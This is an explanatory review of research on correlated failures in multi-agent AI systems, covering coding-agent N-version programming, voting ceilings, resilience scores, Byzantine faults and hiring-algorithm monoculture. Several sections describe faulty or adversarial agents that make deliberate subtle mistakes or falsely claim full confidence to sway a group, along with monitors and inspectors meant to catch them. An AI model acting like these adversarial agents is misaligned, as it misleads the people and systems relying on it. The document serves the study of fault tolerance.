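Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, which has kept N-version programming to a few specialised uses. AI agents make the extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five coding tools running a total of 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts in all. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

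Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The others failed together far more often than independence predicted, with at least two programs wrong on 429 inputs rather than about 115. Changing the language or the tool often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the circle through the corners is much bigger than necessary. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits two other conditions about angles, where the wording was ambiguous.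 But the circle requirement seems clear enough, and the agents' trouble with it looks more like shared difficulty.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is worth doing.

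Voting protected less well against the shared mistake than the averages suggest. The worst program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average would be about 173 failures per program. Most of the improvement therefore comes from outvoting one bad program. The remaining counts almost exactly fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. If so, a program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared fault, and a random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two programs with it, which is enough to defeat the vote.

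The acceptance test probably wouldn't have caught the shared fault either, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

This was one specification, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program, so another run would give somewhat different counts.

### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more problems than the earlier experiments had. They chose 224 programming-contest tasks, leaving out those that nearly every model solved and those that nearly every model failed. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt. As before, a program had to pass a few basic tests before it could be included in a vote.

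A program, or a group of programs that vote, counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To judge whether this was a large or a small gain, Nogueira and colleagues divided it by the gain that the same programs would have achieved with independent failures:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

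Voting delivered 0.43 of what independence would have given for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so adding versions hardly changed the proportion. The calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally difficult, which is one of several baselines that researchers dispute.

Effectiveness dropped most when all the programs came from one model, to 0.27 for three versions and 0.24 for five. Groups that shared a programming language scored 0.37, and groups of three that shared a prompt style scored 0.41, only slightly below mixed groups. An operator who gives copies of one model different instructions, hoping they will check one another, is therefore varying the least important of these three factors.

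Some pairs of models worked much better than others. Groups drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and five-version groups reached an effectiveness of 0.69. But no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. The twelve models did not include the largest systems available, and stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures, so the proportions may differ for the best current models.

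Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. In one problem, which involved working out how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests. Yet most of the programs had the same fault: they used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. This shared fault does little harm to a vote on those tests if it makes different programs fail on different inputs. But a different set of grids might make all the programs fail together, which is a reason to distrust the result on new inputs.

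### An agent and its copy

Votes are less common in practice than one agent passing its work to another, often a second copy of the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this arrangement on 18,000 simulated jobs in retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. Ordinary code, rather than another model, checked whether each agent had kept to its rules. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran on the same model, a smaller one from the same company, or a model from Google.

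When both agents used the same model, the sender failed on 39.4% of the jobs and the receiver on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of the jobs, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the 2,418 jobs where at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177, or 90%.

Part of this overlap may come from the handoff, since an agent that receives bad work is more likely to produce bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not separate the two causes, but they ran further trials in which the agents worked in parallel and never saw one another's output. In those trials, when at least one of two copies of the same model failed a job, both failed about 83% of the time, so the handoff can't explain all of the overlap.

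Using a different model for the receiving agent weakened the association between failures in all three arrangements. Once the models were different, using a different company made no reliable difference. The simple overlap was lower with the smaller model from the same company (74%) than with Google's model (79%) because the smaller model failed much more often, on 51% of the jobs, and many of these were extra failures of its own. Such failures lower the overlap without making the agent a better check on its partner, so the lower figure doesn't show that buying from a single company is safer. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used a statistic that allows for different failure rates, the gap between the companies was no longer significant.

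Whether correlated failure is bad depends on how the agents work together. In the handoff, a job succeeded only if both agents did their part properly. This happened on 60% of the jobs, compared with the 38% expected if failures were independent, because the failures were concentrated on the same jobs. Correlation helps when every agent has to succeed, but it does harm when one agent is supposed to replace another or catch its mistakes, as when a reviewer checks a writer's work. Failure independence is therefore a sensible target for the redundant parts of a system, but not for every pair of agents.

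The models in this experiment were small and failed on more than a third of the jobs. Better models would fail less often, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much the remaining failures would overlap.

### A ceiling on what any choice of answers can achieve

These results each concern a particular way of combining agents. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a limit that applies to a whole class of systems, those that send a question to one or more models and return one of their answers. For example, a router picks which model to ask, a vote picks the most common answer, and a cascade asks a cheap model first and turns to an expensive one if the first answer seems uncertain.

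The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. A router, vote or cascade that picks from the models' answers can't be right on those questions, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β. Its gain over the best single model is therefore at most 1 − β minus that model's accuracy. The limit doesn't apply to a system that can produce a new answer, for example by combining correct parts of two wrong answers or by looking something up.

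People who build these systems usually report a different number, the error correlation ρ, which measures how strongly two models' errors go together. With three or more models, ρ doesn't determine β. Chen proves this with three models that are each wrong half the time. Every pair is independent, so ρ is zero and both models in a pair are wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions, but β can still take different values.

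| None wrong | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong (β) | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the middle row, the three models err independently, each with a probability of one half. In the top row, either no model or exactly two models are wrong on each question, so at least one is always right. In the bottom row, either one model is wrong or all three are. Comparing the models two at a time would give the same figures in all three cases.

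The last column also shows a limitation of β. In the top row β is zero, so a perfect router would never be wrong, but a majority vote would be wrong three quarters of the time. In the bottom row a perfect router would be the least accurate, yet the majority vote is the most accurate. A low β means that a right answer is usually available somewhere in the pool, but the system may not choose it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same gap when they tried to guarantee a minimum success rate for four agents running on one model. All four succeeded on 53% of the jobs. Without assuming anything about how failures were related, the researchers could guarantee at most about 25% from the success rates of single agents and pairs. Including the rates for groups of three raised this to 41%.

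### Measured ceilings

Chen measured β on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, though some tests used only part of the pool. It included most of the leading models on sale in June 2026.

| Task | Models | Questions that every model got wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Contest programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
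| Graduate science, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | about 0 | below about 3% |

The counts are small, so the differences between mathematics, programming and written science answers may be due to chance. In mathematics, all 67 models failed together about two and a half times as often as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The prediction was exact for two models and got steadily worse as the pool grew. A buyer who relies on pairwise correlations is therefore most likely to underestimate how often all the models fail together when the pool is large.

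The contrast between the two science rows is more informative, because the 79 questions with written answers also appeared in multiple-choice form, where at least one model got each question right. A panel of five models graded the written answers, and β was 24.1% if all five had to accept an answer and 3.8% if one was enough.

Multiple-choice tests probably make the pool look safer than it is. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so with dozens of models, at least one will nearly always be right by luck. This lowers β without giving a router any way to identify the correct answer. A team that wants to know how its agents fail together on open-ended work should test them on that kind of work.

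### When combining beats the best single model

In mathematics, the best model answered 83.6% of the problems correctly and the ceiling was 94.8%, a gap of about 11 percentage points. In multiple-choice science, the gap was about 15 points. Closing either gap would be a large improvement, if a system can do it.

Chen's attempts to route each question to a model that would answer it correctly mostly failed. On a mixed set of fairly easy questions, a router trained to predict which of 15 models would be right captured 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from zero. Three more sophisticated routers did no better. One of them, a language model that read each question and a description of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time. The wording of a question is evidently little help in predicting which model will get it right when the good ones disagree.

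Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easy ones. Two weak models can outvote a strong one, and adding a weaker model for variety makes that more likely. Nogueira and colleagues similarly found that no group of programs beat the best model.

Combining models did help when they were about equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers. With three answers per vote, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more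 correlated (0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

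## The view that recovery from failure should be the target

In Chen's study of 67 models, there were 17 mathematics problems that no model could solve. Some faults will get past any choice of components, so writers who treat recovery as the target judge a system by how much it loses when it fails, how it gets back to work and whether it copes better the next time.

Designers can't list every fault in advance, especially for agents that receive new model versions, new tools and instructions from strangers. Feldman and colleagues conclude from this that designers should keep a broad mixture of components. Another response is to prepare for failure in general, with saved work, a tested restart procedure and a substitute ready to take over. These help after many kinds of fault, including some that nobody predicted. Operators can also rehearse a restart immediately, whereas they may never collect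 enough data to show that two reliable programs fail independently.

### Scoring a recovery

The usual way to measure recovery is to plot the system's performance over time. The curve starts at the normal level, drops when the disturbance strikes and then recovers fully, partly or not at all. The features that matter are how far performance falls, how long the recovery takes and the level at which it ends. Many scores combine these by using the area under the curve to calculate the work the system did as a share of what it would normally have done.

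Suppose two teams of agents each process 100 insurance claims an hour, and a faulty update hits both. Team A drops to 20 claims an hour for two hours and then returns to 100. Team B drops to 84 and stays there.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level (claims an hour) | 20 | 84 |
| Time to full recovery | 2 hours | none within 20 hours |
| Share of normal work done in 2 hours | 20% | 84% |
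| Share of normal work done in 10 hours | 84% | 84% |
| Share of normal work done in 20 hours | 92% | 84% |

After ten hours, each team has lost 160 claims, so their scores are equal. Team B scores better if the measurement stops earlier, and Team A if it stops later. An insurer can work through a backlog, so it would probably prefer Team A. If the teams were handling emergency calls, two hours at a fifth of normal capacity could be a disaster, and Team B would be the safer choice. Anyone who sets a resilience score as a target should therefore also specify the measurement period and the lowest acceptable capacity.

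### Cooperative resilience

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to "anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from, and transform" when events threaten its members' joint welfare. To measure it, they run the group once without a disturbance, to get a reference curve, and once with it. The score for one disturbance is:

J = (tᵢ + F × Δt_f + G × Δt_r) ÷ (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r)

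Here tᵢ is when the disturbance begins, Δt_f is the time from then until the lowest point, and Δt_r is the time from the lowest point to the end of the recovery period. F is the area under the performance curve during the fall, divided by the area under the reference curve for the same period. G is the same ratio for the recovery.

When the reference curve is flat, J is average performance as a share of normal, with the time before the disturbance counted as full performance. Both claims teams score 0.84 over ten hours if the update arrives at the start. If ten normal hours come first, both score (10 + 8.4) ÷ 20, or 0.92, though the damage is the same. So scores can be compared only between tests with the same timing.

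Because the definition includes transformation, the method rewards groups that improve from one disturbance to the next. Two successive scores combine as:

(J₁ + J₂) ÷ 2 × (1 + J₂ − J₁)

A group that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56 overall, and one that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84. The reward for improvement seems too generous, since a group that scores 0.8 both times gets only 0.8. A designer could raise the overall score by making the first response worse.

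The last step combines several measures of welfare using the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low values, so a group can't easily make up for a collapse in one measure by doing well on the others. If three measures score 0.9 and a fourth scores 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.6, while the ordinary average is 0.75.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the score on a simulated orchard. Agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more are left on the tree, but a tree that loses its last apple disappears permanently. The researchers measured welfare by the numbers of apples and trees, how equally the agents shared the apples, and how hungry the agents were. Some groups consisted of agents trained by trial and error, and others of agents running on GPT-4, which received the scene as text and had no training in the game.

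In one set of tests, apples vanished one, two or three times, with each apple having a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing each time. In another, two greedy bots joined the group for a while. The trained agents generally outscored the GPT-4 agents when apples vanished, but the GPT-4 agents did better when bots intruded. After the bots left, the GPT-4 agents changed how they harvested, while the trained agents did not.

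Some groups scored higher after three disturbances than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that these groups had become more tolerant of disturbance, but the formula includes a bonus for improvement, so a poor first response could also produce this pattern.

The original score also compares each group with its own undisturbed performance, so a group that does badly anyway has little to lose. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by using one baseline for all groups, which allowed a comparison of people with GPT-4 agents. A greedy bot was present throughout. Groups of people scored higher than groups of GPT-4 agents at every level of disturbance. The ability to exchange messages helped the GPT-4 agents considerably but the people only a little. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison is more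 useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current agents.

### What the score leaves out

A resilience score doesn't identify who bears the loss, because the method merges the agents' separate curves into one before comparing it with the reference. The equality measure shows that some agents got fewer apples than others, but not which ones. If the claims teams worked for a benefits office, it would matter a great deal whether the 160 delayed claims came from people with savings or from people who couldn't pay the rent.

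Area-based scores also let later gains offset earlier losses, because performance above the reference counts in the group's favour. That makes sense for a backlog of claims, which later work can clear, but later work doesn't undo a wrong medical decision.

Performance curves also leave out the effort of recovering, so *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures recovery cost, the extra work an agent needs to get back to acceptable performance, relative to the work it had left when the disturbance struck. Two agents may return to normal equally fast, one by correcting a single step and the other by repeating the whole job several times. Their performance curves would look the same, but the second agent would cost far more to run.

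### Random failures and the number of agents

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, use a different curve, with the error rate on the horizontal axis instead of time. Their agents answer a question separately, revise their answers after seeing those of the agents linked to them, and finally vote. In each round, each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer, independently of the others. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at that error rate, the score is:

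R = (average of F(p) as p goes from 0 to 1) ÷ F(0)

No agent gets repaired in these tests, so R measures how well a group absorbs failures, not how well it recovers from them. R also divides by F(0), so a poor group can score well. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a ten-agent network answered only 40.6% of chess questions correctly but had a resilience score of 0.812.

Zhou and colleagues first tested 30 randomly linked groups on the chess task. Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links, as expected when agents fail independently and the group votes. Adding agents and links costs money, so they then looked for better arrangements of a fixed number of each. They trained one model to predict an arrangement's resilience and another to propose arrangements that would score well. They also collected cases in which an agent's neighbours had corrected or misled it, and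 had a stronger model use these cases to rewrite each agent's instructions.

With ten agents and ten links, the method scored 0.813 on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 0.785 for the best existing method. It spread the links evenly, while two of the other methods left some agents with no links. The revised instructions told agents to check their neighbours' answers and be wary of misleading ones.

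The instructions seem to have mattered more than the links between agents. On mathematics and general knowledge questions, an existing method that improved only the links scored 0.38 to 0.57, while two methods that improved only the instructions and used random links scored 0.72 to 0.85. On chess, the two approaches did about equally well. An operator with an existing team may therefore gain more from telling agents how to treat one another's answers than from changing who talks to whom.

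### One faulty agent in a chain, a flat group or a hierarchy

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one member of a team unreliable and measured the damage. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. They tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures, on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging the quality of texts.

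Scores out of 100 fell by an average of 23.7 points in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. They fell by 10.5 in flat groups, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchies. Programming scores fell the most, by 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation.

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies and attribute their advantage largely to the top agent seeing several answers from agents doing the same job. But this is redundancy, which a hierarchy with only one agent in each role would lack. The six systems also differed in size, roles and instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of structure. Faults higher up did more harm. In one two-agent system, 29.3% of programs passed their tests when the agent writing the code was faulty, compared with 25.3% when the agent giving the instructions was faulty.

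Two remedies worked well. The Challenger tells every agent to question the work it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that checks and corrects every message. In a three-agent chain, the pass rate was 76.2% without a fault and 43.3% after one agent's instructions had been rewritten. Using both remedies raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Huang and colleagues had added the faults in this test to one agent's work, so the other agents had a reasonable chance of recognising them. Agents running the same model would find it harder to notice a mistake that the model makes naturally.

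### Crashes and replacements

An agent can also fail by stopping. In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2026) compared four communication protocols, the rules agents use to find and message one another. Eight agents in a ring searched for answers to questions that required several pieces of information. Every 120 seconds, the researchers killed three agents, which later restarted and rejoined.

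The ring took about eight seconds, including a fixed two-second restart delay, to recover under every protocol. Recovery time alone would have made the protocols look equally good, but they differed in how much of the earlier performance came back. In the minute after recovery, the agents found answers at 98.9% of the previous rate with the A2A protocol, but at only 81.3% with Agora. Du and colleagues treat the rate of finding answers, which was only about 15% even before the crashes, as a sign that messages were getting through and not as a measure of correctness.

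They also built a router that picks a protocol for each task, and report that it cut recovery time from 8.00 to 6.55 seconds. But for this task the router picked A2A, which had taken 8.00 seconds without the router, so the improvement must have come from something other than the choice of protocol.

In that test the crashed agents came back by themselves. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) built a system that replaces agents that fail. Each agent has a small monitoring program that all its messages pass through. The monitor checks another agent's work against the requirements of that agent's role and asks for a new attempt if the work falls short. If an agent fails repeatedly or doesn't reply in time, a separate manager creates a new agent with revised instructions to take over the role.

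Lee, Kim and Woo shut down agents at random, scrambled words in their instructions and scrambled their messages. The table gives success rates for building desktop applications, alongside those for Huang and colleagues' two remedies.

| | No disturbance | Agents killed | Instructions scrambled | Messages scrambled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and Inspector | 68.1% | 4.5% | 19.3% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
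| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% |

The remedies that had repaired nearly all the damage in Huang and colleagues' chain were almost useless when agents stopped working, because an inspector can correct only the messages it receives. A high recovery rate after one kind of fault is therefore not evidence that a system will recover from other kinds.

MA-Mesh needed both checking and replacement. On a web development task with all three disturbances, it succeeded 49.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% without checks by other agents and 4.1% without replacement. It identified every killed agent, because a missing reply is easy to detect, but only 82–84% of the agents with scrambled instructions or messages in the desktop task.

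The tests assume that the monitors and the manager never fail. Lee, Kim and Woo leave such failures to the underlying computer infrastructure, which could restart a crashed manager but wouldn't detect one that kept making bad replacements.

### Agents that send arbitrary wrong messages

The hardest faults to tolerate are those in which a component may send any message, including different messages to different recipients. Engineers call these Byzantine faults, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if its non-faulty members still reach agreement. In the classical problem, this is possible only if fewer than one third of the members are faulty.

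In a group of three agents, one faulty agent can prevent the other two from agreeing. Suppose a coordinator sends an order to two workers, who then compare what they received. Worker 1 received "deploy", but worker 2 says it received "cancel". Either the coordinator sent conflicting orders or worker 2 is lying, and worker 1 can't tell which. If worker 2 is lying, worker 1 has to obey the honest coordinator and deploy. Worker 1 has the same evidence in both cases, so it has to deploy in both. By the same reasoning, worker 2 has to follow the order it received. A faulty coordinator can therefore make one worker deploy and the other cancel. With a third worker, the workers could decide by majority vote. This reasoning applies when nobody can prove what the coordinator sent, for example with a signed message.

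Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that language-model agents far exceed this limit and stay reliable with six of seven agents "malicious". The six agents ran on a weaker model than the seventh (in one set of tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4o mini) and were not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers picked the ten questions in each task because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one didn't.

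The six weaker agents, called "malicious", were often right, so the group was far from having six traitors. In a pilot test on school mathematics in which every agent could message every other, the seven agents' average accuracy before discussion was 62.9%. Even if the stronger agent answered every question correctly, the other six must have been right about 57% of the time.

In another set of tests, all six weaker agents were wrong on every question at the start, and the group still ended with the right answer every time. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate, from an agent's internal activity, how likely its answer was to be correct. The agents then adopted the answer with the highest estimate. The result depends on accurate readings of every agent's internal activity, which a real traitor would not provide.

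In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. They applied Zheng and colleagues' method to a group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always reported full confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, with every agent linked to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50%. On 30 common-sense questions, it fell from 85% to 17%.

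Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about themselves. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to F that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that the designers expect any sound agent to have.

The links between agents must be dense enough to survive this filtering. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more links to agents outside it. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer survives the filter, and the network stays connected. This keeps answers circulating, but whether agents keep the right ones depends on how well they can score them. Lee, Yun and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong.

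With this method, the strong agents' accuracy on the 100 mathematics problems fell only from 81% to 78%. In a harder test, four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol worked on competition mathematics with three adversaries, which made up more than a third of the group. The four agents still got 93% right, compared with 10% under the earlier method. But they had got 100% right before communicating, so although the method limited the damage from adversaries, these agents would have done better not to communicate at all.

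None of this breaks the classical limit, because the agents faced a different problem. An agent that can work out a sum doesn't need to trust six others that give a different total. But the two workers had no way to calculate which order the coordinator had really sent. Lee, Yun and colleagues explicitly assume that every question has a well-defined correct answer, and their adversary only ever repeats a weak model's answers with false confidence. When agents have to agree on whose instruction came first, or on whether to cancel a release, the limit of one third remains the safer assumption.

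### Faults that every agent shares

The main objection to this evidence is that nearly all the faults affected agents separately. Zhou and colleagues made each agent fail independently, although all of them ran on the same model. Huang and colleagues corrupted one agent at a time, and Du and colleagues always left five of the eight running. Identical models often fail on the same jobs, so a team that passes all these tests may still have no protection against its most likely serious fault, which is many agents failing at once.

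Zhou and colleagues' resilience score depends heavily on whether agents fail independently. Suppose a misleading document makes every agent fail on the same questions, a share p of the total, and failed agents are never right by luck. The group's accuracy is then (1 − p) × F(0), where F(0) is its accuracy when no agent fails. The average as p goes from 0 to 1 is half of F(0), so the resilience score is 0.5, however many agents the group has and however they are linked. With independent failures, the groups that Zhou and colleagues designed scored between 0.77 and 0.86, and they exceeded 0.5 only because some agents kept working when others failed.

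Replacement has the same weakness. If an agent fails because of a flaw in its model, a new agent running on that model will probably fail too. The limit of one third doesn't help either, because a document that fools every copy makes all the agents faulty at once.

This objection counts more against the tests than against recovery as a target. A recovery plan can include a fallback outside the group, such as an earlier version of the model, another company's model, a simple set of rules or a person who takes over. If a provider's outage stops every copy, a second provider can restore the service. The experiments on faulty and crashed agents didn't test any such fallback, so they provide little evidence of how well one would work.

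A fallback is also useless until something detects the failure. Crashes are easy to notice, but a mistake that all the agents share may go undetected. The part of the system that detects failures therefore has to fail independently of the agents it watches, even if nothing else does. In an encouraging result from Lee, Kim and Woo, success with scrambled messages rose from 67.9% to 85.8% when only the monitors were moved from GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini 3 Flash. But the new model was also more capable, so the gain may have had nothing to do with the monitors and agents using different models.

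Some shared faults also destroy what the system needs to recover. In the comparison with people, the GPT-4 agents tended to pick the last apple on a tree, and their groups emptied the orchard within 250 steps. With the trees gone, nothing could grow back. The people mostly left at least one apple on each tree, and in a longer game with slower regrowth they kept more than half of the trees alive for 1,000 steps.

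## The view that one good, accountable system can serve better

Backups, monitors and second suppliers all cost money, and the second supplier's model may be worse than the first. A designer could instead spend that money on making one system as good as possible and giving someone clear responsibility for it. The fullest defence of relying on a single algorithm comes from Hedden and Raghavan, even though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 hiring model that formalized the worry about monoculture. They argue that some objections to monoculture fail and the rest apply mainly to crude versions of it, but they don't claim that monoculture is always better. Experiments with language models also support using a single system on performance grounds, since mixing models or adding agents often fails to beat one good model.

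### Exclusion with a fixed number of jobs

The exclusion objection is that if all firms use the same hiring software, they may all reject the same applicant. Hedden and Raghavan answer that rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, even with a shared ranking, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up heads the next firm's list. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however many algorithms the firms use.

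Each person's risk can stay the same too. Suppose two firms hire one person each from candidates A, B and C, and firm 1 chooses first. An observer behind what Hedden and Raghavan call a veil of ignorance knows nothing about the algorithms and treats every possible ranking as equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank three candidates in six ways, and C misses out in the two that put C last. With separate algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings, and C misses out in 12 of them:

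- Firm 1 puts A first (two of its six rankings) and firm 2 prefers B to C (three of its six), which makes six pairs.
- Firm 1 puts B first and firm 2 prefers A to C, which makes another six.

Both 2 in 6 and 12 in 36 are one third. Separate algorithms both put C last in just 4 of the 36 pairs, but C can also miss out by coming second on both lists and losing to a different rival at each firm.

Creel is concerned with CV screening, where software decides which applications a person will read. With separate algorithms, more people do get their applications read by a human, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is worth much to someone who still doesn't get a job.

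The argument doesn't apply where one person can succeed without taking a place from someone else, as with speech recognition or opening a bank account. Hedden and Raghavan accept a version of this point for film awards, since one actor can win them all, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

### Which people miss out

A shared algorithm may change who goes without a job, even if the number of people without jobs stays the same. Peng and Garg (2023) studied this in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, using the model already described, in which an applicant gets a job if any firm scores them highly enough. Applicants have their own preferences among the firms and take the offer they like best. Firms adjust the score they require until their places are full.

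Suppose two firms have jobs for half of a pool of equally good applicants. With a shared score, the firms set the bar so that half the applicants pass. Everyone who passes gets two offers and takes their favourite. With separate, independent scores, the same bar would give 75% of applicants at least one offer, so the firms raise it until each accepts only 29.3%. Each firm then rejects 70.7% of applicants, and both reject 0.707², or half. Half the applicants still find a job, but only 59% of those hired get their first choice.

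Peng and Garg prove that under a shared score everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. A shared score also removes the advantage of applying widely. In the example with separate scores, an applicant has a 29.3% chance of a job if they apply to one firm and a 50% chance if they apply to both. With a shared score the chance is 50% either way. This matters for fairness because applying costs money. Peng and Garg cite US figures in which students who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

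The disadvantage of a shared algorithm falls on strong applicants, whose prospects depend on a single noisy measurement. Peng and Garg simulated 1,000 applicants for 500 jobs at 25 firms. With separate scores, nearly everyone hired was among the better applicants, but with a shared score, the firms missed some of the best and hired some of the weakest. A strong applicant may therefore have a better chance of getting their ideal job under monoculture but a worse chance of getting any job. The exclusion objection still holds in a weaker form, because a shared algorithm excludes more of the strong applicants, though not more people overall.

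### Bias and accountability

Monoculture seems riskier for a particular group because one algorithm is more likely to be biased against it than ninety algorithms are to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a group can be excluded without ranking last on any list, as candidate C can. Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole group therefore depends on the algorithms available. If every one of them ranks some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate ones may not. If none of them does, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could by chance.

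They see no obvious reason to prefer one of these assumptions. However, their test counts only cases in which every member of a group goes without a job, so it would exclude a bias that doubled a group's unemployment, which would do serious harm. Peng and Garg note that their own results don't address the spread of racial or socioeconomic bias.

Hedden and Raghavan's point about detection is more persuasive. Under monoculture, hiring outcomes follow directly from one ranking, so an auditor has only that ranking to test, and fixing it helps everybody. With many algorithms, outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. There may be no single firm responsible for a pattern that all of them produce together.

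A single system makes this kind of accountability possible but doesn't guarantee it. Hedden and Raghavan recall a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which firm after firm rejected a job applicant. He later learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. Nobody had used that single point of control to protect him. Accountability also doesn't always require a single system, because a team can have someone clearly in charge, as when Srinivasan and colleagues named one agent as safety lead.

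### Effort and gaming

One objection to firms sharing a single score is that an applicant can't learn from a rejection and do better at the next interview. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work. They add that a mixed system gives people more ways to improve their chances through effort, but this often favours those with money and time. Suppose half of all colleges accept one entrance test and half accept another. A student with the money and time to prepare for both can compete for every place. If all colleges accept either test, most students will prepare for just one, and preparing for both no longer lets a student compete for more places.

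A shared algorithm also lets applicants use the same tricks everywhere to raise their scores without becoming better candidates. Suppose a trick adds 10 points on one algorithm and nothing on nine others, while real study adds 3 points on all ten. If every firm uses that one algorithm, the trick helps an applicant more than studying. If firms use ten separate algorithms, the trick may still be worthwhile for someone who cares mainly about one firm. But if all firms use the average of the ten, the trick adds only 1 point and study adds 3. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a crude monoculture may encourage gaming, whereas a single system built from many algorithms could discourage it.

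### Pooling many algorithms into one system

They give the same answer to the objection they find strongest, that a single algorithm uses less information and explores fewer options than many do. They accept this objection when the shared algorithm is only about as good as each of the separate ones. But one system could contain all the separate algorithms and combine their scores, so it could at least copy what the separate firms would have done, and it can often do better. For example, the average of four independent estimates has half the typical error of a single estimate.

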